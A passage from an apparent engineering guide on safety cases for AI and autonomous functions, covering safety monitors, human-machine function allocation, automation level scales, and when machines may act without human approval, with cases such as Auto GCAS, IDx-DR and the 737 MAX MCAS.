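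A second channel can also do harm. If either channel can stop the crane, the system misses fewer people but makes more needless stops. If the AI only gives advice, the argument depends on a person recognising its mistakes in time, and the team has to show separately that this is possible.

In civil aviation, designers express this division through development assurance levels, which run from A, the most demanding, to E. According to Fenn and colleagues, an AI working alone must meet every safety requirement of the function it performs, which they think is unlikely to be acceptable unless those requirements are minimal. If a simple monitor can disconnect the AI, designers might assign level A to the monitor and level C to the AI. This protects against wrong outputs, but it assumes that losing the function is less serious than producing them. If losing the function would be dangerous, the aircraft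 needs a backup and a way to detect when the AI has failed so that the backup can take over. The division makes the developers' task easier, but level C still requires evidence, and developers have no agreed way to provide it for AI.

### Safe AI and AI used safely

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers concentrate too much on making AI itself safe. Citing two papers from 1993, they hold that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical software, so engineers also need to understand or control how the model works internally, which restricts them to less capable kinds of AI. They would instead let conventional equipment keep the system safe and use AI to make the system work better.

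They illustrate this with a car. AI could handle adaptive cruise control and warn of vehicles in the driver's blind spot, while conventional devices keep the car in its lane and prevent collisions. These devices could follow a cable buried in the road and use radar or lidar (laser ranging) with simple rules to avoid obstacles. The example is less convincing for public roads, where someone would have to lay the cable and simple rules might make the car brake for harmless objects. The design would suit a port or factory better, because the owner controls the site.

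Winther and Fredriksen's more practical proposal is to add AI to a plant that already has a trusted control program. A monitor decides in each control cycle whether the AI or the existing program controls the plant. If the plant also has an independent safety function, such as a reactor trip system, the team has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. Winther and Fredriksen consider the remaining problem mainly one of reliability, because an AI that controls the plant badly would trigger unnecessary shutdowns.

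Frequent shutdowns can also reduce safety. If the safety function fails once in 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If the AI increases the demands to ten a year, the same function will fail about once in 100 years. Winther and Fredriksen use the monitor to prevent such an increase, so the safety requirements should limit how often the AI may trigger the safety function.

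Other plants have no independent safety function and depend on the control program for safety. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the team has to show that the monitor returns control to the old program before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old program can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail. This works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time, so a chemical tank that warms over several minutes is a better candidate than a vehicle approaching a pedestrian.

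Winther and Fredriksen would even allow the AI to keep learning in service, because the monitor does not depend on how the AI works. Adelard would accept this only where the system can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI. The positions are compatible if the monitor and the old program can handle everything the AI might do, but their ability to do so is the hardest part to prove.

### Does a good guard make the AI unnecessary?

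One can object that if a guard can keep the system safe, the team should install the guard and leave out the AI. Adelard accepts part of this reasoning and would expect engineers to use a conventional program instead of AI if one could determine the correct output for every input.

But a guard only has to recognise or prevent dangerous outputs, which can be much easier than finding the correct one. For example, an AI system might propose a sequence of movements for a robot, and a conventional simulation could check it before the robot moves. The simulation can reject a dangerous sequence but cannot generate a good one. The crane's limiter is also useless by itself, because it only softens stops that the model commands. Adelard points out that an AI system like the robot's could be justifiable even if most of its proposals fail, provided that the check reliably identifies the good ones.

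The objection is much stronger when the guard would prevent the same accidents as the AI. Suppose a fence around the lifting area would reduce the port's accident rate from 10 to 7 per million lifts, and adding the trained model would reduce it to 6.8. Together they would prevent 3.2 accidents per million lifts, but the model should be compared with the fence alone, and it would prevent only 0.2 more. No realistic trial could confirm such a small difference, so the port would have no good safety reason to add the model.

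An AI function that doesn't improve safety might still be justified for another reason. Winther and Fredriksen think that engineers usually want AI for purposes other than safety, such as smoother or more efficient control. In that case, the team should claim that purpose as the benefit and show that the AI doesn't make the system less safe.

A guard can also be so strict that it removes the AI's benefit. Adelard notes that tight limits make a system easier to monitor but prevent the AI from doing some of what it could. Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor that checks each output may reject an unusual command that would have worked better than the conventional one. A monitor that watches the state of the plant can wait longer before it intervenes, which gives the AI more freedom but leaves the plant less time to recover.

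Even when a guard makes every output safe, the team has to show that the AI is useful. Adelard observes that a random number generator would be just as safe within such limits. The team can test whether the AI is useful by putting a simple conventional controller behind the same guard. If the controller performs as well as the AI function, the project does not need AI.

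## Dividing the work between person and machine

People usually keep part of the work even when a system has an AI function and a guard. In the port example, the model can stop a load without anyone's approval, but the driver still lifts, steers and lowers it. A reviewer could not tell from the label "semi-autonomous" which tasks the crane does alone, so the team has to set the degree of autonomy for each task. Engineers call this function allocation.

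### Four stages within a task

The team can divide even a single task between person and machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Suppose a hospital uses pumps that give patients an opioid painkiller after surgery. The patient presses a button for each dose. Opioids can slow breathing dangerously, so the hospital wants the pump to pause when this happens. Pausing the drug and restarting it are separate tasks, and the team might allocate their stages like this:

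| Stage | Pausing the drug | Restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Automatic: sensors measure breathing and blood oxygen | Shared: sensors take readings, and a nurse examines the patient |
| Analyse it | Automatic: software works out whether breathing is failing | Mostly manual: the nurse looks for the cause, with a graph of the readings |
| Decide | Automatic: the pump needs no approval | Manual: the nurse decides |
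| Act | Automatic: the motor stops | Shared: the nurse confirms at the bedside, and the motor starts |

The two columns differ because a needless pause leaves the patient in pain until a nurse arrives, whereas a wrong restart could be fatal.

McDermid and colleagues use a similar cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and note that conventional components, trained ones or a mixture can carry it out. Whether the pump is autonomous depends only on the decision stage, not on the type of component used, as with the light barrier and the trained detector.

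A manual decision may also give the nurse less control than the table suggests. If the display showed only "safe to restart" and hid the readings, the nurse could do little except agree. The allocation should state what information the person deciding will have.

The four stages are a useful checklist, but people may not work through them in order. A nurse might silence the alarm before looking at the patient. In *Response to Kaber*, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The team can use the stages to find tasks, but it needs other evidence to predict how well people will do them.

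### What people and machines do better

An older tool is a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. They listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at reacting quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine work and calculating. The approach later became known as MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At".

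For the pump, the list suggests a sensible first division of work, in which the machine watches the breathing all night and the nurse deals with unusual cases. But some entries are out of date, because trained models now recognise many kinds of patterns well. A general comparison is also little help in judging a particular sensor on a particular ward. Automation is also only one way to make up for a human weakness. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts's three main remedies were training, design and automation. If nurses overlook slow breathing because the display is confusing, a better display may be enough.

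Dekker and Woods (2002) make a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. They argue that moving a task from a person to a machine also changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what cannot solve the problem of coordination.

Before the hospital had sensors, a nurse visited every hour to count the patient's breaths and might also notice pale skin, a kinked tube or a confused answer. When sensors count the breaths, the nurse may visit less often, and these other checks disappear although nobody decided to drop them. The nurse also gets new work, such as reattaching sensors, answering false alarms and finding out why the pump paused.

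Parasuraman and colleagues had also warned that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it, but they disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether a method for allocating functions can help. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". A requirements team needs to ask this, but it also has to write down who pauses the pump. A reasonable compromise is to allocate the tasks, list the work that this leaves or creates for the person, and revise the allocation until the list stops changing.

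The team should start dividing the work early, because the division affects the displays, staffing and training. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an aviation research project, recommends considering coordination as early as possible in the design. The team should also compare more than one allocation. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review that treats allocation as a choice among alternatives with different trade-offs. For the pump, one alternative is to sound an alarm and let the nurse decide whether to pause the infusion. This would cause fewer needless pauses, but the drug would keep flowing until someone arrived.

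### Scales of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation, which designers still use. In paraphrase, they are:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
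| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

From level 6 upwards, the machine can act without a person's prior approval, so it is autonomous. However, the level does not show how much control a veto provides, which depends on the time allowed. Ten minutes may be enough to consider an action, but half a second is not. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also barely covers gathering and analysing information, which the four-stage model treats separately.

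A project may have to use the scale of its own industry. SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for road vehicles in its standard J3016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses four levels for AI in aviation (summarised in EASA, 2026). Its latest draft guidance divides the top level into 3A and 3B, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The table compares what the levels specify about monitoring and taking over.

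| Level | Who monitors | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|
| SAE 0 to 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, even without a warning |
| SAE 3 | The vehicle, within its operating context | A person who is ready to drive, when the vehicle signals |
| SAE 4 | The vehicle, within its operating context | Nobody; the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself |
| SAE 5 | The vehicle, wherever a person could drive | Nobody |
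| EASA 0 and 1 | The person, who makes every decision | No takeover, because the person is already in charge |
| EASA 2 | The person, who oversees automatic decisions and actions | The person, who can override at any time |
| EASA 3A | The machine, with a person at a distance | The remote person, after an alert |
| EASA 3B | The machine, or a separate system that oversees it | Nobody |

The change from SAE Level 2 to Level 3 matters most to a driver. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road and notice when to intervene. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away until the car signals. At its own Level 3, EASA (2026) expects new kinds of operations in which the person is remote or absent.

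EASA's Level 3 guidance is still a draft, and its sub-levels may change following the consultation that closed on 12 August 2026. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these prepare the industry for future requirements at Levels 1 and 2. A team planning a Level 3 system should therefore discuss its plans with the agency early.

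The same level number can mean very different things on different scales. At level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine only narrows down the options. At SAE Level 3, a car drives itself until a person has to take over, and at EASA Level 3B, no person is there to take over. A requirement that mentions a level must therefore name the scale and its edition.

A level of autonomy describes how work is divided between person and machine, but doesn't justify that division. A manufacturer assigns an SAE level based on what a feature is designed to do, not how well it does it. A slow shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in city traffic can both be Level 4, although their hazards have little in common. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a statement in which EASA classifies AI systems by their authority and uses safety impact as a separate, additional criterion.

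Like "the system shall use a neural network", the requirement "the vehicle shall be Level 4" prescribes a solution without stating the need. It also leaves out tasks beyond driving, such as helping a passenger who falls ill. The team should first allocate the tasks between person and machine, then look up the corresponding level.

### Listing the tasks: a cockpit with one pilot

The team lists the tasks in normal, degraded and emergency operation, assigns each one to a person or the machine, and records the reason. It then checks who is responsible for each outcome and writes the requirements. British defence projects have to analyse every mode of operation, which is good practice for other projects too.

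*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) shows how much work the list alone can take. The study, written for NASA by researchers from the aerospace company Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, examines a cockpit in which a machine takes over much of the work of one of the two pilots.

Alves and colleagues began with what the two pilots do now. One flies the aircraft while the other watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists. They interviewed a pilot with experience of two-pilot business jets and went through the cruise, approach and emergency landing phases of flight. For each of the smallest tasks, they noted what triggers it, what information it needs, what the pilot does and what should result.

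The scenarios also include disturbances. During the cruise from Seattle to Phoenix, the crew encounters other traffic, ice and a blocked tube in the system that measures airspeed and altitude. During the approach, the controller changes the runway. In the emergency, the co-pilot is incapacitated and there is no alternate airport within 25 miles. A team that reuses these scenarios for single-pilot flight should add the corresponding emergency, the loss of the only pilot.

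Alves and colleagues suggest that the essential reason for having two pilots may be that each can give the other a second opinion, a task that a list of switches and radio calls would miss. A machine that replaces one of the pilots has to question a doubtful command and give a reason, which can be difficult. In 1978, the pilot flying Air India flight 855 misjudged the aircraft's situation and did not change his mind when the crew pointed out the problem. A machine that only displayed its reasoning might not have changed his mind either.

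The remaining pilot also gets new work, which is the kind of change Dekker and Woods had in mind. The machine may have a newer or older version of a procedure than the pilot. When its recommended action therefore differs from the one the pilot would take, the pilot has to find out why and decide which version to follow.

### Assigning tasks when something fails

Teams often specify that the person takes over in degraded and emergency modes. Conventional autopilots work this way, disconnecting when they can't handle a situation and leaving the pilots in control. Alves and colleagues point out that a pilot flying alone may be fighting a cockpit fire when the autopilot disconnects. McDermid and colleagues likewise want developers to plan for cases where the system is outside its operating context and handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

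Alves and colleagues propose that the machine should "never give up", even where nobody can certify that its actions are safe. Their example is Air France flight 447, which lost its airspeed readings in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors. The recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. A machine could do this while the pilot looks for the fault, but no one could certify it as safe, because the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small at high altitude.

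Alves and colleagues suggest relaxing the certification requirements for such emergencies. Air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if the pilot had declared an emergency, and the machine would try to land as soon as possible. This is reasonable if the alternative is no control at all. But they recognize that developers could use the proposal to avoid strict certification in difficult cases that need it, and that the machine might enter the emergency mode when it shouldn't. A team that adopts the proposal should list the conditions for entering the mode and explain why no certifiable option covers them.

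The pump needs the same treatment. Part of its allocation record could look like this:

| Mode | Task | Who does it | Reason | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Give a dose when the patient presses the button | The pump, within set limits | The patient knows how bad the pain is | The doctor who set the limits |
| Normal | Check the skin, tube and alertness | A nurse, every two hours | No sensor covers these signs | The nurse on duty |
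| Degraded: a sensor falls off | Pause the drug and call a nurse | The pump | Nothing is measuring the breathing | The ward manager, who arranges cover |
| Emergency: breathing is failing | Pause the drug | The pump, without approval | The nearest nurse may be minutes away | The doctor who approved the pause rule |
| Emergency: breathing is failing | Help the patient breathe | Clinical staff | The pump cannot do it | The senior clinician present |

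A reason such as "the machine is better at this" is too vague for the record. "The nearest nurse may be minutes away" is better because someone can measure it, but it doesn't by itself justify removing prior approval. That also requires evidence about the time available and the consequences of a wrong pause.

### Responsibility and requirements

The person responsible for an outcome need not be the one who does the task. The pump pauses the drug, but a doctor is responsible for the rule that makes it do so. The team can check the record by going through the possible outcomes, including those in which nothing happens. Suppose the pump pauses correctly at a change of shift, but the alarm goes to a nurse who has just left. The record has a gap if it doesn't list who was responsible for arranging the handover.

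The University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction* draws on interviews with air traffic controllers and a trial in which a person simulated an automated decision tool. It calls a clear division of responsibilities vital. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask who remains responsible when automation is advanced, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operation. Naming someone as responsible is not enough if that person had no means of influencing the outcome.

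Alves and colleagues propose that at every moment of a flight, either the pilot or the machine must have accepted responsibility for flying the aircraft. A monitor can check this rule during flight, and the rule prevents a handover in which each leaves the flying to the other. It establishes who is in control but not who is accountable for the result, so the team still has to name a person to be accountable while the machine is flying.

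The team then turns each row of the record into requirements. Alves and colleagues recommend structured sentences in which certain words have fixed meanings. "While" introduces a particular state, "when" a normal event and "if" an abnormal one. With invented figures, two requirements for the pump could read:

> If the patient takes fewer than 8 breaths per minute for 30 seconds, the pump shall stop the drug within 2 seconds. While the pump is in pause mode, it shall not deliver the drug until a nurse confirms the restart at the bedside.

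Like the requirements for the robot hall, these two sentences don't name a technology. Alves and colleagues also described what the cockpit system must do without specifying its design.

The study by Alves and colleagues also shows why the detailed requirements matter more than the level. They studied levels 8 and 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine need not report every action. But they want the machine to explain any action that the pilot did not command and to keep the pilot informed throughout the flight, which is closer to level 7. A supplier given only the level number could build a machine that reports much less to the pilot than Alves and colleagues intended.

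They interviewed only one pilot and covered three phases of flight, so their list is a starting point. They aimed to identify the issues, not to show that one pilot and a machine are as safe as two pilots. They think only simulation, experiment and experience can establish whether a pilot and a machine can discuss a problem productively.

The person's tasks need requirements too. If the hospital's plan depends on a nurse reaching the bedside within three minutes, the ward needs enough staff, an alarm that alerts whoever is on duty, and training in what to do next. The pump's manufacturer cannot provide all of this, so it has to state these needs as conditions of use, and the hospital has to accept them before connecting the first patient.

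## Arguing that the machine must act without prior approval

The hospital's allocation record lets the pump pause the drug without approval because the nearest nurse may be minutes away. The hospital could mean that patients would come to harm if the pump had to wait for a nurse, or that the ward runs more smoothly when nurses don't have to answer every alarm. These two reasons for autonomy need different proof.

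### "Must be autonomous" and "works better if autonomous"

A function must act without prior approval if no practicable approval process would meet a mandatory requirement. To prove that none would, the team designs the best approval process it can, with a clear alert and enough trained staff, and shows that it still fails to meet the requirement.

If a function would also meet its requirements with prior approval, but acting alone is faster, cheaper or easier on the staff, autonomy is useful but not necessary. The team then has to compare the two arrangements, state the size of the benefit, and show that the autonomous one leaves no more risk than the other. Many sensible uses of autonomy are of this kind, and the team should not describe them as necessary.

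In both cases the team has to count the errors that an approver would have caught. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, waiting for a nurse to approve a pause would harm 5. If the pump acted alone, wrong pauses would harm 2, but a nurse would have refused one of those pauses. Removing approval would then prevent 5 injuries and add 1. If it added 10, the hospital would have shown that approval is too slow, but not that the pump can safely act alone, and it might have to give up the function.

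A team that argues the machine must act without prior approval usually gives one or more of five reasons: there is too little time for approval, the communication link is poor, people cannot safely be at the location, there are more decisions than the staff can handle, or people perform the task worse than the machine does.

### Too little time

The time a person needs to approve an action has four parts:

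> human time = link delay + noticing + deciding + acting

The link delay includes the time to send the alert to the person and the time to send the reply back. Prior approval fails if the human time exceeds the time budget in the situations that carry the risk. The budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

Suppose the port's crane driver works from a control room. A camera picks up a person 6 metres from the load's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, who will be under the load in 4 seconds. A gentle stop takes 1.5 seconds, so it must begin within 2.5 seconds. The model takes 0.3 seconds to recognise the person, which leaves 2.2 seconds for the driver to approve the stop.

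In trials, drivers take 2.0 seconds on average to approve a stop: 0.2 for the link, 0.8 to notice the alert, 0.6 to decide and 0.4 to press the button. A third of the stops would come too late if they needed approval, because one response in three takes longer than the 2.2 seconds available. One in 20 takes longer than 4 seconds.

The team should therefore use a slow percentile of response time, chosen to match the safety requirement. If the requirement tolerates one late stop in 100, the 99th-percentile response has to fit within the time available. The team should time the whole response instead of adding up a slow figure for each step. A driver who is slow to notice an alert may still decide quickly, so the sum would usually exaggerate the delay.

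Showing that people are too slow takes far fewer responses than showing that they are fast enough. By the 3/*n* rule, the port would need about 300 responses without a late one to show that fewer than 1 in 100 are late. Five late responses in 50 would be strong evidence that the rate is higher, because a true rate of 1 in 100 would produce five or more in less than one in 5,000 trials of that size. The drivers have to be trained and busy with their normal work, or the results will be biased.

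The average time budget can also mislead, because most people may approach the load from far away while most injuries happen to people who step out from behind a container 3 metres from the load's path. They reach the path in 2 seconds, so the budget is only half a second. The port could let the model act alone in these cases and have it ask the driver when there is more time.

Before claiming that the machine must act without prior approval, the team should try an earlier warning and slower operation. If the camera raised the alert at 12 metres, the driver would have 6.2 seconds to respond, but many of the alerts would be for people who would turn away before reaching the load. If the load moved more slowly and stopped in 0.75 seconds, the driver would have 2.95 seconds, which is still too little for the slowest responses. The team could also consider a veto, where the model starts the stop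 at once and the driver can cancel it. The model would still act autonomously, but the driver would keep some control.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The argument that there is too little time for prior approval is unusually strong for automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, wrote that most collision avoidance systems on fighters depended on the pilot to act on a warning. They argued that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that also takes control. A pilot may be disoriented or fixated on a target, and strong acceleration can make a pilot unconscious and unable to respond to any warning.

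The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and starts a climb at five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS uses conventional logic, so the argument for its autonomy does not depend on AI.

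Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives three design requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must leave the pilot free to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

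Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the purpose of the system. The order makes sense because on almost every flight the pilot is in no danger of hitting the ground, so the system can only do harm or get in the way. The second requirement also explains why an earlier warning was not enough. F-16 pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a warning early enough to allow for a slow reaction would often sound during normal flying.

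In 1998, a team of engineers flew more than 350 test manoeuvres to show that the system could prevent accidents and to find out where it would hinder a mission. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later adjustments to the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude margins, which widened the protection and reduced needless activations.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that one of the pilots was unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent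 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

These figures come from organisations with a stake in the system, and a count of saves covers the accidents it prevented but not the risks it added. A reviewer would also want the number of flying hours and of needless recoveries. Still, no form of prior approval would have worked for the unconscious pilot.

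### A slow or unreliable link

Suppose an underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline 3 kilometres below its ship and communicates by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A request for approval and its reply take 4 seconds to travel, not counting the time someone on the ship needs to decide. This delay justifies autonomy if a current would carry the vehicle into the pipeline within 3 seconds, but not if the vehicle can hover while it waits.

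If the team argues that the link to the operator is too unreliable for the machine to wait for approval, it needs a log of delays and outages at the actual site, in good and bad weather. A supplier's promise of 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of outage a year, and it doesn't specify whether those hours would come as one long gap or thousands of short ones, which matters to the argument. The team should also check whether the link tends to fail when the danger arises, as it might if a storm causes both.

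The team should first consider adding a second communication link, operating the machine more slowly, and getting approval in advance. If the operator can foresee the decisions, they can approve the route and each manoeuvre before the dive. Acting without prior approval is then justified only for decisions that nobody could foresee and that cannot wait for an answer.

### A place where people cannot safely be

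Radiation, fire or toxic gas can justify sending a machine instead of a person, but a person may still be able to approve its actions from somewhere safe. If a robot cuts radioactive pipes in a sealed cell, an operator outside can watch by video and approve each cut.

The team therefore has to show how much harm people would suffer at the site, for example with measurements of the radiation dose, and why a person at a distance cannot approve the action. The reason a remote person cannot approve it is usually a lack of time or a poor link, so danger at the site is rarely enough on its own to justify acting without approval. An exception is a decision that depends on something cameras and sensors cannot convey, though better cameras, or approval of the cuts in advance from a survey of the pipes, may remove even that exception.

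### More decisions than staff can handle

Suppose one nurse at a central desk has to approve every pause for 40 pumps. Each pump raises 3 alerts an hour, and each alert takes 20 seconds on average to assess. The nurse receives 120 alerts an hour and spends 40 minutes on them, which seems manageable. But if the alerts arrive at random, two out of three will find the nurse busy with another patient. With a second nurse, about one in six alerts would have to wait, and with a third, about one in 30. (This uses the standard queueing formula, which assumes that assessment times vary widely.)

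The evidence should cover the busiest periods and include the number of decisions, the time each one takes, and how long each can safely wait. Even a long queue may be harmless if the decisions are not urgent.

Hiring more staff is the obvious measure to rule out first. If the hospital could hire two more nurses at a reasonable cost, autonomy would save money but would not be necessary. If there are too few qualified people to hire, the argument that autonomy is necessary is much stronger. The hospital can also reduce the number of decisions, for instance by using sensors that fall off less often.

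### Worse human performance on the task

A test in which the machine beats a person doesn't show that the machine should act without approval. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 dangerous weld defects and an inspector finds 80. If the inspector reviews the model's results, the two together might find 95, because the inspector corrects some of the model's mistakes. They might also find only 85, because the inspector overrules the model when it is right, and only this lower result supports removing the inspector.

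The team has to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases, giving the person the time and equipment they would have in normal work. Before arguing that the machine must act without prior approval, the team should try better training, a clearer display, or a veto limited to the kinds of cases that people judge well.

### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a specialist

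Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) bases the case for the system mainly on access to specialists. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and their primary care doctors may not feel comfortable examining the retina.

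The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The developers finalised the system before the trial began. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took more extensive images, which a specialist reading centre graded. Abràmoff and colleagues could analyse results for 819 of the 900 participants.

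| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the system detects | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: patients without it whom the system clears | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |

The measured sensitivity exceeds the 85% target, but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true value could miss the target. The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, though it detected all 16 with the most advanced form. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, which shows how much a result can change with the operating context.

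The system could not use the images of another 33 participants, 10 of whom had the disease. A clinic should therefore refer such patients to a specialist rather than treat a missing result as a negative one.

The evidence that humans perform worse is suggestive. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. They saw different patients from those in the trial, so comparing their figures with the trial's results is not fair. The trial also relied on human experts to grade the reference images, so it could not have shown that the system beats the best human readers.

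Showing that the system must be autonomous also requires ruling out the weaker measure of sending the photographs to a human reader elsewhere. Abràmoff and colleagues note that researchers have studied remote reading widely, but want a result while the patient is still at the clinic. An immediate result is an advantage because a patient who leaves without one may never return. But the trial did not compare the system with remote readers or measure whether more patients received treatment. It supports the claim that the system is accurate enough to work alone, but does not establish whether it needs to.

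The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR partly because of these results. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA's first ever clearance* (2018) gives the system's current name as LumineticsCore. Another team tested a different autonomous system for the same disease on 942 people at 15 primary care and eye care sites.

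### MCAS: authority based on poor assumptions

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which acted without the pilots' approval and, like Auto GCAS, used conventional logic. Boeing had added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail.

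The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both accident flights, the sensor in use gave a false high reading, so MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could cause a problem.

Boeing relied on the pilots to correct such an error. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes its reasoning. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and act at once. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The simulator tests for this rating reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects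 of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, those effects included a shaking control column and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings.

Boeing had evidence that pilots could respond slowly. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. A Boeing document gave the typical reaction time as about 4 seconds and described a reaction slower than 10 seconds as catastrophic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives the 4-second figure as one reason for the "major" rating. In effect, Boeing used the typical response time where it needed a high percentile of response times.

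The FAA made a similar assumption after the first crash. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More MAX Crashes* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the agency expected 99 out of 100 crews to react successfully within 10 seconds. Even if that had been right, one crew in 100 would have failed, and the agency projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the model's service life if nobody corrected the problem.

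Boeing also increased the authority of MCAS during development. At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds. Aviation Week reports that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments for the new version, whereas the NTSB mentions that pilots evaluated it in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed the same. On either account, the rating did not reflect the combination of alerts that the accident crews faced.

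The 2.5-degree limit also applied only to each command. If the pilots adjusted the stabiliser and the false reading continued, MCAS could issue another command 5 seconds later, starting from the stabiliser's new position. On the first accident flight, it activated more than 20 times. Boeing had set tighter limits on MCAS in a military tanker, where it used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

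A team that removes approval because people are too slow also has to calculate whether a person could correct a wrong action in time. If a crane driver can't approve a stop within 2.2 seconds, the port shouldn't assume that the driver can cancel a wrong stop before the load swings. The limits on the machine have to keep a wrong action harmless until a person has had time to correct it.

### Limiting the machine's authority

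Most of the changes to MCAS that FAA (2020) describes are limits of this kind. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It stops while the pilots still have enough control over the aircraft's pitch. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

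The requirements should set such limits from the start. The table gives possible limits for the port's crane, using invented figures, and shows where similar limits apply in the three cases.

| Limit | Requirement for the crane | Similar limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The model may stop the load gently, but not lift, steer or restart it | IDx-DR can recommend a referral, but not treat the patient |
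| Place and conditions | Only above the marked quay, in winds below 12 metres per second | The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Duration | One stop per detected person; the driver regains control once the load is still | The revised MCAS acts once per high-angle event |
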